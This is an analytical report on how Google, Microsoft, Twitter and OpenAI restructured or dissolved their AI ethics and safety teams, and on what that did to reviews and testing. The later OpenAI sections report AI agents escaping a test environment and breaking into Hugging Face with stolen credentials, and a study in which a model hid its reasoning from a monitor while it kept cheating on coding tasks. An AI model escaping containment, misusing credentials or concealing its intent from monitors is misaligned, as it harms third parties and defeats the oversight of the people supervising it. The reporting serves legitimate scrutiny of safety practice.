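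Google had hinted at a reason for the change in its 2023 update, where it wrote that it was working to "integrate and expand" its AI Principles operations across functions as generative AI entered more of its products. This reason had some merit, since thirty people in one office could not have followed every product at a company of Google's size, and some product areas had already developed their own reviews.

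Three months later, Sundar Pichai announced the second move in his note to employees. He wrote that Research's Responsible AI teams would join DeepMind to be closer to the models. He also told staff that Google had recently moved other responsibility teams into trust and safety, where it was spending more on testing AI. He argued that the two shifts together would make accountability clearer and strengthen "the feedback loop between models, products, and users".

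In 2024 Google apparently thought that some responsibility staff should work beside the people building models and others beside the people policing products. Its August 2026 explanation, about bringing responsibility teams closer together, continues the policy of placing staff beside those who police products but is hard to reconcile with placing them beside model builders. The work may have changed since 2024, for instance if most testing now happens on finished products, but testing a new model for CBRN risk still seems to require working closely with its builders at least as much as fairness research does.

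As far as outsiders can tell, the two moves involved only some of the same people. The 2024 note named no individuals and gave no headcount, and Google hasn't published a list of the 90 people who moved in 2026. Some researchers who came to DeepMind in 2024 may have joined Helen King's team afterwards. Their earlier work differed from that of King's team, though. The responsible-AI work Google described from its research division in 2022 and 2023 focused heavily on reducing unfair bias, for example by developing a better scale for skin tones and speech recognition for more accents and dialects. It would therefore be wrong to say that Google moved the same team into DeepMind and then out again.

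The overlap between King's evaluators and former members of Gennai's team may matter more. By early 2026 Google had divided the leadership of its responsibility work between Richardson and King. Former members of Gennai's team had gone to trust and safety, which Richardson led. If they are still there, the 2026 transfer puts them in the same division as King's evaluators, and they could tell the evaluators how their own earlier move into global affairs went.

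### What happened to the reviews and the principles

In its 2023 update, Google reported more than 500 AI Principles reviews that year, more than double the number in 2022. Gennai's team had its last full year in 2023. The company's reports published in 2025 and 2026 don't appear to include a comparable number.

Google continued some form of review. Its *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) describes launch requirements for models and applications, and executives "with expertise in responsible AI" who study the test results before deciding on a launch. The company's 2026 report refers to centralized expert risk reviews guided by the AI Principles. Google may well be examining more products than in 2023, through a more reliable process, but outsiders cannot tell how many of the 500 reviews would still take place under the new system, or whether reviewers still ask the same questions.

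Google now reports figures for adversarial testing instead. By early 2025 its Content Adversarial Red Team had completed more than 150 exercises, and in 2025 alone it completed more than twice as many. Testing increased after Pichai promised to invest more in it. An exercise can show that a chatbot gives instructions for making a bomb, but not whether Google should sell face recognition to a police force, which was the sort of question the 2018 process was meant to answer.

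In February 2025 Google also rewrote its AI principles. The old text ruled out four kinds of application: technology likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and anything that contravenes international law and human rights. The new text dropped this list and is organized around bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative partnership, though it still refers to international law and human rights. In *Responsible AI*, its post about the change, Google wrote that it updates its policies "when the need arises".

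Since the revision, reviewers who object to a weapons project can no longer point to a rule against it. They have to argue that the benefits don't substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks, and a product team can always offer a more hopeful estimate. In 2022 Gennai's team had been developing a method for judging surveillance projects, which was meant to help reviewers interpret a ban that no longer exists. An outside group that specializes in business and human rights was helping to develop it.

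There is no sign that splitting up the team led to the revision. Thirty reviewers could hardly have stopped Google's leaders from changing the company's own principles. But if the team had still existed, its manager would have had the job of explaining what the old list had prevented.

At least one safety researcher later left Google over its military work. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published in July 2026, Turner writes that he fought the company's AI deal with the Pentagon from the inside and left after Google signed it. According to him, Demis Hassabis insisted that the AI Principles "haven't changed". This is one person's account of the dispute. Employees had objected to work for the same customer in 2018, and had persuaded Google to give up a contract and write a list of prohibitions.

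### The five tests

Gennai's team is the closest precedent for King's because it remained a recognizable unit in global affairs for more than a year. It seems to have depended heavily on invitations for access to models and the people building them. In 2018 Google wrote that it wanted to encourage teams to consider whether the principles affected their projects, and in 2022 product teams were still requesting reviews through an internal website. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who soon became known for claiming that LaMDA was sentient, told Tech Brew that some teams, such as YouTube, actively sought ethics reviews but were exceptions. By 2023 Google was reviewing all generative AI projects, so access probably became broader after the move to global affairs. It is unclear whether reviewers could test models thoroughly or only read teams' descriptions of them.

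Staffing looks like the weakest point. With about 30 people and more than 500 reviews, the team had roughly one review per person every three weeks, even if everyone on it worked as a reviewer. In 2022 Google also had 423 volunteers who could spend up to a fifth of their time advising on the principles, equivalent to about 85 full-time staff if they all used the full allowance. But volunteers needed their managers' approval, so the team depended on the rest of the company for much of its capacity. An unnamed former employee told Fox Business that reviews had no deadline unless a product was about to launch, and that Google assigned them without a consistent method. One anonymous source is weak evidence, though the description fits an overworked team.

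The team's power over releases shrank in Google's own descriptions, as it did in the Bard case. In the early account, reviewers could decide whether or not to pursue a project. The 2022 update lists approval, approval with recommendations, and "more holistic rework", depending on the product area, but not refusal. Google may only have been naming the usual outcomes, and extensive rework could delay a product for months. Even so, a reviewer who wanted to stop a launch could have cited the early account more easily.

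It is harder to judge whether the team became less independent, because the Bard episode is the only reported case of a manager overriding its findings while it was in global affairs. Nobody has reported that an unwelcome conclusion hurt the team's budget or anyone's career. Gennai left suddenly, but the published accounts don't establish why, and she had supported the launch.

Google's publication figures are almost useless for judging how freely its researchers could publish. In 2021 Google counted more than 200 papers and articles on related topics in 12 months. In 2023 it described a database of more than 200 publications since 2012, and in 2025 it claimed more than 300 papers in total. It was evidently counting different things, so the totals can't show whether researchers published less after any of the reorganizations. Google published its reviewers' findings only for cases it selected.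 Its 2023 update discusses Bard at length, including the limits on personal pronouns, but apparently omits that members of the review team had advised against launching the chatbot.

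## Microsoft and Twitter: ethics teams cut by layoffs

Google kept most of its reviewers employed when it moved them, but Microsoft and Twitter used layoffs to cut their ethics teams. Twitter cut its machine-learning ethics team about a week after Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. Microsoft moved most of its Ethics and Society team to other jobs that same month and laid off the rest in March 2023. Microsoft said its product teams now did the work, and its later reports contain enough figures to test part of that claim.

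### Rules, advice and help for designers

Microsoft's responsible-AI program had three main parts. The Aether committee, formed in 2017, brings together researchers in subjects such as fairness and safety and advises the company's leaders. The Office of Responsible AI, founded in 2019, writes the rules and leads reviews of the riskiest projects, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024). The Ethics and Society team helped the people designing products apply those rules.

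Most of what the public knows about that team comes from *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, a March 2023 article in the technology newsletter Platformer, which interviewed current and former employees and obtained a recording of a staff meeting. One former employee said colleagues would read the office's principles and not know how to apply them. The team showed them how and wrote rules where there were none. It also designed a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which designers imagined how a product might hurt someone, at a stage when they could still change the product.

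Ethics and Society's work was different from writing rules or testing a finished model, so keeping the committee and the office didn't necessarily preserve it.

The Office of Responsible AI also helps to shape new laws and standards, so Microsoft combines risk reviews with public-policy work in one office. Critics of Google's transfer dislike roughly this arrangement.

### From thirty people to none

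At its largest, in 2020, Ethics and Society had about 30 employees, including engineers, designers and philosophers. The October 2022 reorganization left about seven.

John Montgomery, a corporate vice president of AI, explained the cut at a meeting, and Platformer obtained the audio. He told the team that Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, wanted to get OpenAI's newest models and their successors to customers quickly, and that the pressure from them was "very very high". Because of that pressure, he said, much of the team would move to other parts of the organization.

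One employee asked Montgomery to reconsider, saying the team's deepest concern had always been the company's negative effects on society. He said he didn't think he would, because "the pressures remain the same". He denied that the team was going away and said it was "evolving", with product teams taking on more of the work and the central group giving up some of its abilities and responsibilities.

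The recording is unusually good evidence because it captures an executive telling the affected staff that they were being moved because the company wanted to ship faster. Accounts of launch pressure at Google, by contrast, rest largely on unnamed employees. The money at stake makes the executive's explanation easy to believe. Microsoft had invested $11 billion in OpenAI, and it told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year.

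The recording explains the dispersal better than it explains the layoff. On March 6, 2023, as the company cut 10,000 jobs, Montgomery told the remaining members on a video call that the team was ending after all. He may well have meant what he said in October. But the dispersal probably made the layoff more likely, even if nobody planned it, because a team of seven with a reduced role was easier to cut than a team of thirty and had already struggled to carry out its plans.

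### The warning about artists

In 2022 the team wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator, which used OpenAI's DALL-E system to make pictures from written requests. In testing, requests containing only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, produced images "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". The team expected this to harm artists and bring complaints. It also objected to OpenAI's new terms, which gave users full ownership of the images they made. The team wrote that granting such ownership was ethically suspect if the software had reproduced somebody else's work.

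The memo suggested that Microsoft could block requests that named living artists, or build a marketplace that offered an artist's own work to anyone who searched for the name. Employees told Platformer that the company did neither before it launched the tool in a few countries that October. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns, and that the memo had led to further work by its responsible-AI staff. Both statements could be true if Microsoft made other changes, but it apparently didn't say what it changed.

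Microsoft's ethics team presented the danger to artists largely as a danger to Microsoft. In a memo, it warned of "brand damage" and bad publicity, and argued for a remedy before the brand suffered. This was probably sensible, because a product manager under pressure to launch is more likely to act on a risk to the company. Google's staff feared they would acquire the same habit in global affairs. But Microsoft's team wrote this way from inside an engineering organization, so moving evaluators away from lobbyists may not prevent this.

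### Microsoft's reply and its staffing figures

When the layoff became public, Microsoft said that over six years it had increased the number of people across its product teams and the Office of Responsible AI who were accountable for putting its principles into practice. Meyer (2023) quoted this reply in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* but still took the layoff as a bad sign. Microsoft had kept the office, the committee and an engineering group that built responsible-AI tools, so it hadn't abandoned AI ethics.

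In May 2024 Microsoft reported that its responsible-AI community had grown from 350 people to more than 400 in the second half of 2023, and that more than half worked on the subject full-time. This gives some support to the company's reply, since a company trying to get rid of such work wouldn't usually assign more than 200 full-time staff to it.

But the comparison begins in mid-2023, several months after the layoff and most of a year after the dispersal, so it can't show whether Microsoft had more such staff than before it broke up the team, which is what its critics wanted to know. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024) pointed out that the increase included existing employees, so it doesn't equal the number of new hires.

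Some of those employees were probably Responsible AI Champions, whom senior leaders choose from their own organizations to advise colleagues on the rules. Microsoft had more than 140 champions, over 50 of whom joined in 2023, and listed them among the sources of the community's growth. A champion can be very useful to a product team, but an engineer who takes on the role alongside an existing job adds much less capacity than a full-time ethicist, though both would presumably count as one person in the total.

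Center for AI Policy's *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024) estimated that at most 4% of Microsoft's AI workforce worked on responsibility. The advocacy group assumed that the 400 people working on responsibility, many of them part-time, amounted to about 300 full-time jobs, and divided this by an outside estimate of 7,133 AI employees in March 2023. The calculation is rough because Microsoft hadn't published how much time the part-time members spent on this work, and there is no agreed share that would be enough.

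At its peak, Ethics and Society would have made up about 7% of a community of 400. Microsoft could therefore have replaced the whole team with people who did other work, such as preparing for new regulations, and the published total would still have gone up. A headcount is good evidence that a company employs people under a label it chose, but it can't be used to tell whether anyone still does a particular job or whether managers listen to them.

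### More reviews, with no new staff total

In their accounts of governance, Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) and Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describe the community at length without updating the total. The company publishes figures on the amount of reviewing instead:

| Work | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of sensitive uses, such as health care or systems that could restrict human rights | 300 in 2023 | More than 450 from July 2025 to June 2026 |
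| Reviews of generative AI products and features | More than 1,300 in 2024 | Nearly 2,500 from July 2025 to June 2026 |
| Operations by the central red team, which attacks products to find flaws | 67 in 2024 | More than 100 in 2025 |

The growth in reviews suggests that Microsoft has not lost interest in checking its products. But 2,500 reviews a year is about ten every working day, so either the number of reviewers has grown a lot or many of the reviews are brief. Microsoft acknowledged in 2026 that it was tailoring the reviews. Employees answer a few factual questions about a product, and software then directs them to the requirements that apply. Microsoft has also added quality checks on the result.

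This system is reasonable for a company with thousands of launches because it leaves experts more time for difficult cases, but it catches only the risks that fit one of its questions. The Ethics and Society team existed partly because product teams could read a principle without recognizing that it applied to them, and a short form could have the same problem.

The company's counts also cover cases submitted, and it doesn't appear to publish how many launches its reviewers delayed or refused. If all 2,500 products went ahead with small changes, the reviews might have been excellent, because teams fixed serious problems early, or too weak to stop anything.

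An up-to-date staff total would be especially useful now because Microsoft offered buyouts to nearly 30% of its workforce in October 2026 (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft offers buyouts to nearly 30% of workforce in ongoing AI shift*). It is unclear how many responsible-AI staff received or accepted an offer.

### The team's work after the team

A company can still get a team's work done after losing the team if other people have the duty, time and standing to do it. Ethics and Society had at least two functions. It helped designers apply the rules, and it asked how a product would affect people who had no say in it.

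Microsoft probably kept the first and may have expanded it. In 2026 it described guidance that turns policy into engineering steps, direct help from experts, and workshops on the risks of AI agents that drew more than 3,000 engineers. Thirty people could hardly have reached that many, so Montgomery's argument for putting the work in product teams had some merit, though the reason he gave at the time was speed.

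The second function is harder to trace, and Microsoft's own case studies offer mixed evidence. One covers Copilot Voice, a feature launched in October 2024 that lets users speak with the company's chatbot. The central reviewers arranged for internal and external teams to attack the feature, and helped the developers test whether it could mimic a real person's voice. Before the launch, the developers added a mechanism that blocks speech that differs too much from the voices on offer.

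As in the artist memo, the problem was software that could imitate an identifiable person, but this time Microsoft adopted a block. The company picked this example itself, and blocking stray voices probably took little away from the product, whereas many users wanted pictures in the style of a famous painter. Still, the reviewers found a harm to outsiders, and Microsoft changed the product because of it.

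In its 2026 report, Microsoft also described a new Sensitive Interactions Policy for chatbots that remember users and hold open-ended conversations. The policy requires techniques to prevent the chatbots from behaving as though they were human and limits intended to keep users from becoming emotionally entangled with them, with stronger protection for young users. The Ethics and Society team might well have asked for such a rule. Google's published framework has no equivalent.

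The case study closest to the old memo is less encouraging. It covers MAI-Image-2, a Microsoft model from spring 2026 that makes pictures in Bing Image Creator, the product the team had warned about. The developers identified explicit violence, nudity and child safety as the key risks. They filtered the training data, tested the model in several stages, and reviewed more than 2,000 images by hand. Microsoft doesn't mention imitation of living artists there. The product may still have a safeguard against it, since a case study needn't list everything, and Microsoft reported in 2024 that it consulted artists' groups about generative AI. But the developers chose which risks to concentrate on, and they left out the one that a separate ethics team had raised in 2022.

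Such a gap would be hard to detect from incident records. Microsoft reported that every serious AI incident it handled in 2024 arose from deliberate misuse, not malfunction or ordinary use. That count would not include an illustrator who slowly loses commissions because customers use an image generator as intended.

### Twitter's machine-learning ethics team

Rumman Chowdhury directed Twitter's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team, which studied the algorithms Twitter was already using and published unflattering results. In 2021 the team found that Twitter's photo-cropping software tended to favor white faces over Black ones. It then held one of the first "bias bounty" contests, which rewarded outsiders for finding further flaws. That October it reported that Twitter promoted right-leaning news sources more than left-leaning ones.

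When Musk agreed to buy Twitter, members of its ethics team foresaw trouble and hurried to share internal studies on disinformation and AI ethics before the sale closed, according to Business Insider, which drew on interviews in Wired. About a week after he took over, Twitter fired all but one of them. Gizmodo found posts from around half a dozen members who said they had lost their jobs, and Chowdhury posted a screenshot suggesting she could no longer open her work email.

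Twitter laid off about half of its staff that day, so Musk may not have singled out the team. But the team lost all but one member, a much larger share, which suggests that the new management put a low value on its work. Chowdhury blamed a misunderstanding, saying in an interview quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2023) that people took ethics teams for part of a "woke liberal agenda" when they were doing scientific work.

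It is unclear whether the remaining member or anyone else at Twitter continued the audits, but one person could not have kept up the same program. Outsiders could, in principle, have done some of the auditing. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics described Twitter as one of the most open platforms for academic study and noted that Musk had seemed to favor transparency when he announced his plan to buy the company.

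After dismissing its own auditors, Musk's Twitter made it harder for outsiders to take over their work. It began charging for the data connection that researchers used to collect posts, with prices of $100, $5,000 or $42,000 a month, according to Research Professional News. Akin Unver, a social scientist in Turkey, told the publication that the changes had wrecked doctoral theses and whole research programs, and that even paying users received incomplete data.

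### The five tests

| | Ethics and Society | Microsoft's reviewers after the layoff | Twitter's ethics team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models and builders | Good: it worked with designers and assessed a product before launch | Probably good: product teams submit launches for review | Good: it studied algorithms in daily use |
| Independence | Weak: its vice president was under pressure to ship | Mixed: the red team is separate from product teams, but champions are not | Considerable, until the sale |
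| Power over release | Apparently only advice | Can set requirements before a launch | No veto reported |
| Staff and computing power | About 30 people, then seven, then none | More than 400 people at the end of 2023, many part-time | One person after the layoff |
| Freedom to publish | Published its design tools; its memo came out through the press | Microsoft selects the cases | Published unflattering audits |

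Microsoft's reviewers probably have more power over releases than Ethics and Society, the team the company dissolved. Microsoft says its experts can add requirements before a launch, whereas nothing in Platformer's account suggests that Ethics and Society could do more than recommend. Someone who cares mainly about stopping dangerous products could reasonably prefer the current arrangement, even though it has no dedicated ethics team.

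Independence is still a problem at the top of the program. Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, lead the Responsible AI Council, which oversees the whole program. Montgomery cited pressure from Scott to move quickly when dispersing the team. Scott's presence gives the council a member who can make engineers change a product, but it also means that a reviewer who wants to delay a launch may be appealing to someone who wants it to go ahead.

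Twitter's team had the most freedom to publish, but the layoff eliminated all but one of its jobs. Other researchers could still read and build on the team's published audits afterward, while the public learned of Microsoft's memo on artists only because a newsletter reported it, five months after the product had launched.

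## OpenAI: safety teams dissolved from 2024 to 2026

Unlike Microsoft and Twitter, which laid off staff, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, usually moved its safety staff to other work. It disbanded three teams between May 2024 and early 2026, and in August 2026 it denied a report that it had disbanded a fourth. Several people who had led the safety work resigned. Most of the evidence about these changes comes from their public explanations and from colleagues who spoke to reporters anonymously.

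### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new research team in *Introducing Superalignment*. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. Companies train chatbots partly by having people rate the answers, and Sutskever and Leike expected this to stop working once people could no longer tell a good answer from a bad one. They planned to build an AI system roughly as capable as a human alignment researcher, then use vast amounts of computing power to have it do much of the remaining work.

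OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be spent over the four years.

Other staff handled the safety of ChatGPT and other current products, so the team was more like the alignment researchers who stayed in DeepMind than like Helen King's evaluators at Google. Its history shows more about promises of resources than about how a reorganization affects product testing.

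The team published its main result in December 2023. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small model as a stand-in for human supervisors. They trained it on correct answers to a task and used it to label new examples, some of which it labeled incorrectly. They then trained a much stronger model on those labels to test whether it would reproduce the errors in them or draw on what it had already learned.

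On language tasks, GPT-4 did better than the model that taught it, which was at about the level of GPT-2, a model several years older. The basic method closed about half the gap between the teacher's performance and that of a GPT-4 trained on correct answers. Changing the training to encourage confident predictions closed nearly 80% of the gap. For example, if the teacher had scored 60% and the GPT-4 trained on correct answers had scored 90%, the student would have scored about 84% with this change.

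The methods worked much less well on the data OpenAI used to teach ChatGPT which answers people prefer, and none of them worked in every setting. GPT-4 had also learned from a great deal of human writing, so good answers may have been easier to draw out of it than from a system that surpasses people. Burns and colleagues called their methods proofs of concept, but they had found a way to run experiments on a problem that researchers had mostly studied in theory or on toy examples.

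### May 2024

Sutskever's departure became public in May 2024, and Leike announced his own two days later. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them.

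An Agence France-Presse report, carried in Trends' *OpenAI disbands team devoted to artificial intelligence risks*, gave a different order of events, in which OpenAI had begun moving team members into other projects and research weeks earlier. If so, the two leaders' exits can't have been the original reason for the dissolution, which may have been one of their reasons for leaving.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, thanked Leike and said the company had to keep improving its safety work as models became more powerful. They argued for rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop". Kahn took this to mean they favored testing models under development over theoretical work on future ones. Sundar Pichai had made a similar argument a few weeks earlier, when he moved Google's responsible-AI researchers into DeepMind.

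The argument has some merit, since the Superalignment team's best experiment relied on an analogy, and researchers who work directly on the newest models may learn more about how those models fail. But Leike had complained about computing power and priorities, and the reply included no commitment to more computing power or explanation of how priorities would change.

### The promise of computing power

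Half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI divided its computing power among teams every quarter, and researchers could ask for more between allocations. Managers routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests for more. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, usually told the team, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

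A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1% to 2%, according to *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a short daily.dev summary for software developers. The figure is secondhand, but it fits what Kahn's sources described.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the promise was vague. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Under the last reading, the reported share was on schedule, but OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months, long before the fourth year, when it would have received the rest.

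OpenAI had also promised the computing power to the problem of controlling superintelligent systems, not strictly to one team, and had said it expected many teams to contribute. It could therefore, in principle, count alignment research done elsewhere in the company. The 20% referred to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would have become a smaller share of its total as it bought more chips. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how much it used for this work, so outsiders can't check whether it kept the promise, even under the most generous interpretation.

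This experience is a reason to be careful about King's assurance that her team will keep its computing power at Google. OpenAI had made its promise publicly, with a number and a deadline, and its researchers still couldn't get the chips. Kahn's sources thought Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its share, and he stopped working at OpenAI after November 2023. So King's team might benefit more from a senior DeepMind executive willing to argue for it whenever Google allocates its machines than from a published percentage.

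### How many people left

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, estimated in August 2024 that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working there on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) remained. OpenAI uses "AGI" for autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported his estimate and named ten people who had left, which makes the estimate plausible. However, it is an informal count by a critic who had quit in April, it depends on whose work he considered AGI safety, and it apparently leaves out any replacements OpenAI hired.

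The team's research paper provides a rough check on Kokotajlo's statement. At least five of its 12 authors, including Sutskever and Leike, had left by the time he spoke. OpenAI could replace them, but probably not quickly, because so few people have worked on the problem.

Kokotajlo described the losses as people "individually giving up" but said he couldn't speak for everyone's reasons. Some who stayed had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects. OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial.

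How much the departures matter depends partly on how seriously one takes the danger of AGI. Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, all prominent AI researchers, thought at the time that fears about AGI were exaggerated, and anyone who agreed could see the departures as a small loss. But Goldman said that AGI safety researchers had developed some of the best methods for controlling existing chatbots. If that is right, the departures may also have hurt OpenAI's current products.

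### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

In October 2024 OpenAI broke up its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how well the company and the world were prepared for AGI. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned (CNBC, *OpenAI disbands another safety team, head advisor resigns*, 2024). According to Fortune (2024), part of the team's work went to Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist, but Brundage didn't say where the other staff were going.

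Fortune also counted Brundage among the people at OpenAI who had faced problems over research they wanted to publish. Before the board crisis of November 2023, Altman criticized Helen Toner, then an OpenAI director, for co-writing an AI safety paper that implicitly criticized the company. A team like Brundage's was bound to cause this kind of trouble if it did its job, because scholars who study whether a company is ready for a dangerous technology will sometimes conclude that it isn't.

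The Mission Alignment team is a weaker example of a dissolved safety team. OpenAI created it in September 2024 and disbanded it in early 2026, moving its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist and had left OpenAI by mid-August. The team was apparently not a technical group. TechCrunch, in a passage quoted by Ftrain, described its job as communicating OpenAI's mission to the public and to employees. Its closure probably made little difference to how OpenAI tested its models, though lists of dissolved safety teams often include it.

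### The dispute over Preparedness

Preparedness is the OpenAI group most like King's. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set it up in 2023 to evaluate models for catastrophic risks before release. In 2024, OpenAI moved him to another research role, Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*.

His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the post in 2025, and OpenAI said that an internal Safety Advisory Group now governed the work. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* noted that OpenAI released a new version of its Preparedness Framework, the rules for this testing, shortly after the newsletter asked for comment. By August 2026 Dylan Scandinaro, a later head of Preparedness, had also lost the title, so the group had had at least three leaders in less than three years.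 Such turnover makes it hard for anyone to build the authority to oppose a launch, even if the staff and rules stay the same.

In July 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, put all of the company's safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left after the reorganization, and Saachi Jain replaced him in the interim. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), the reorganization was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organization under a research leader.

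In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July and divided its responsibilities among senior staff in other teams. OpenAI denied this and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, all reporting to Jain. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologized for repeating the report and wrote that the only change was Scandinaro's removal as head.

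Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, pointed out that nobody disputed the division of the work by subject. The two sides disagree only about whether people with separate leaders still make up a team. The arrangement is reasonable if the dangers call for different experts, but it leaves a gap for dangers that span more than one subject. For example, an AI agent might use hacking to obtain biological data, and somebody has to be responsible for noticing that. Jain may do this herself, though her job covers much more.

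In the same summer, OpenAI placed its safety staff, including its evaluators, under Glaese, an executive who also leads research, while Google moved King's team out of its research laboratory. OpenAI's staff are probably better placed to see new models early. But Glaese wouldn't qualify as the separate risk executive expected under the European Union's code of practice, though OpenAI may have given that role to somebody else.

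The safety leaders who left that summer were part of a larger turnover. The chief revenue officer, a former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy all left within about a month as the company prepared to sell shares to the public, according to Axios's *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). One of Axios's sources called the departures a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders. Heidecke, Achiam, head of ethics Chloé Bakalar and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, may each have left for different reasons, but OpenAI lost four people with long or senior experience of safety or ethics work at about the same time.

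### The Hugging Face attack and the exits of October 2026

The July merger coincided with the worst safety failure OpenAI has disclosed, in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's systems. The merger was too recent to have caused the attack, since whatever testing and containment failed was already in place.

Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that some safety experts thought the models involved might have reached a risk category for which OpenAI's policy called for a temporary halt. As at Google, such a rule takes effect only when someone decides that a model has reached the category. If it is unclear who is responsible for that decision, managers can keep working without openly breaking the rule.

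OpenAI has cut off its own staff's access to a model at least once. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that staff had been using internally. The model failed in ways that existing tests had not covered, so OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring of its behavior over whole tasks, then restored limited access. The response was sensible and came before any public release, but the safety staff learned of the problem only after the model was in use.

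David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned that autumn. In an essay for The Atlantic, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that looking for problems and then improving the safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. He repeated his criticism of OpenAI's culture in an American public radio interview with Simon (2026), *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*. OpenAI replied that it was continuing to strengthen its safety practices.

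According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), Robinson thought the company's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, and he did not blame a missing rule. His account suggests that a better organization chart would not solve the problem, because evaluators on that kind of schedule would be short of time whether they worked in a laboratory, a policy division or an independent office.

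OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The researchers said the company had put its corporate interests ahead of safety. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three broke clear policies on sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both accounts. Korbak said OpenAI had told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He replied that talking to METR was his job.

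Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared. Both might be partly true, since someone could break a confidentiality rule while sincerely trying to help an outside investigator. The dismissals came after METR had published a detailed report in late August, but they could have a larger effect on the next investigation, because employees who aren't sure what the rules allow now have a strong reason to tell outside evaluators as little as possible. The three researchers said the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement inside the company.

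### Testing time and published research

Shortly after OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, news outlets began reporting that the company had cut its testing time. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed GPT-4o's safety testing into about a week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to examine new models, compared with months for some earlier ones.

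Both reports relied heavily on unnamed people, but Chen, OpenAI's research chief, later confirmed the general trend they described. In his July 2026 memo, which WIRED obtained, he wrote that "release cycles have come down greatly" because the company was training models much faster, and that demands on safety were still increasing. He gave this as a reason for bringing safety and research together.

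OpenAI may be able to spend less time on each model without testing it less well, because it can automate more of the work than it could in 2023 and a model that differs only slightly from the last one may need fewer new tests. But some problems take a long time to find. A GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times that some of the model's dangerous abilities had emerged only after two months, and the failures OpenAI described in July 2026 came from a model working persistently on long tasks. A few days of short test questions would be a poor way to find either kind of problem.

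OpenAI still published serious safety research after it dissolved the team. The best example is *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues. Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the researchers had a second model read that text for signs of cheating on programming tasks. The second model caught far more cheating than a monitor that saw only the first model's actions. The researchers also penalized the first model for reasoning about cheating. Under strong pressure of this kind, it learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating.

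This finding is useful because it gives companies a reason to avoid a tempting shortcut that would ruin a good source of evidence. It also addresses the Superalignment team's original problem, since the monitor was a weaker model than the one it supervised. Bowen Baker and Leo Gao had worked on both papers, and Mądry, whom OpenAI had moved out of Preparedness, co-wrote this one. Dispersing the team therefore didn't end this line of research, and in this case it left the researchers free to work with colleagues elsewhere in the company.

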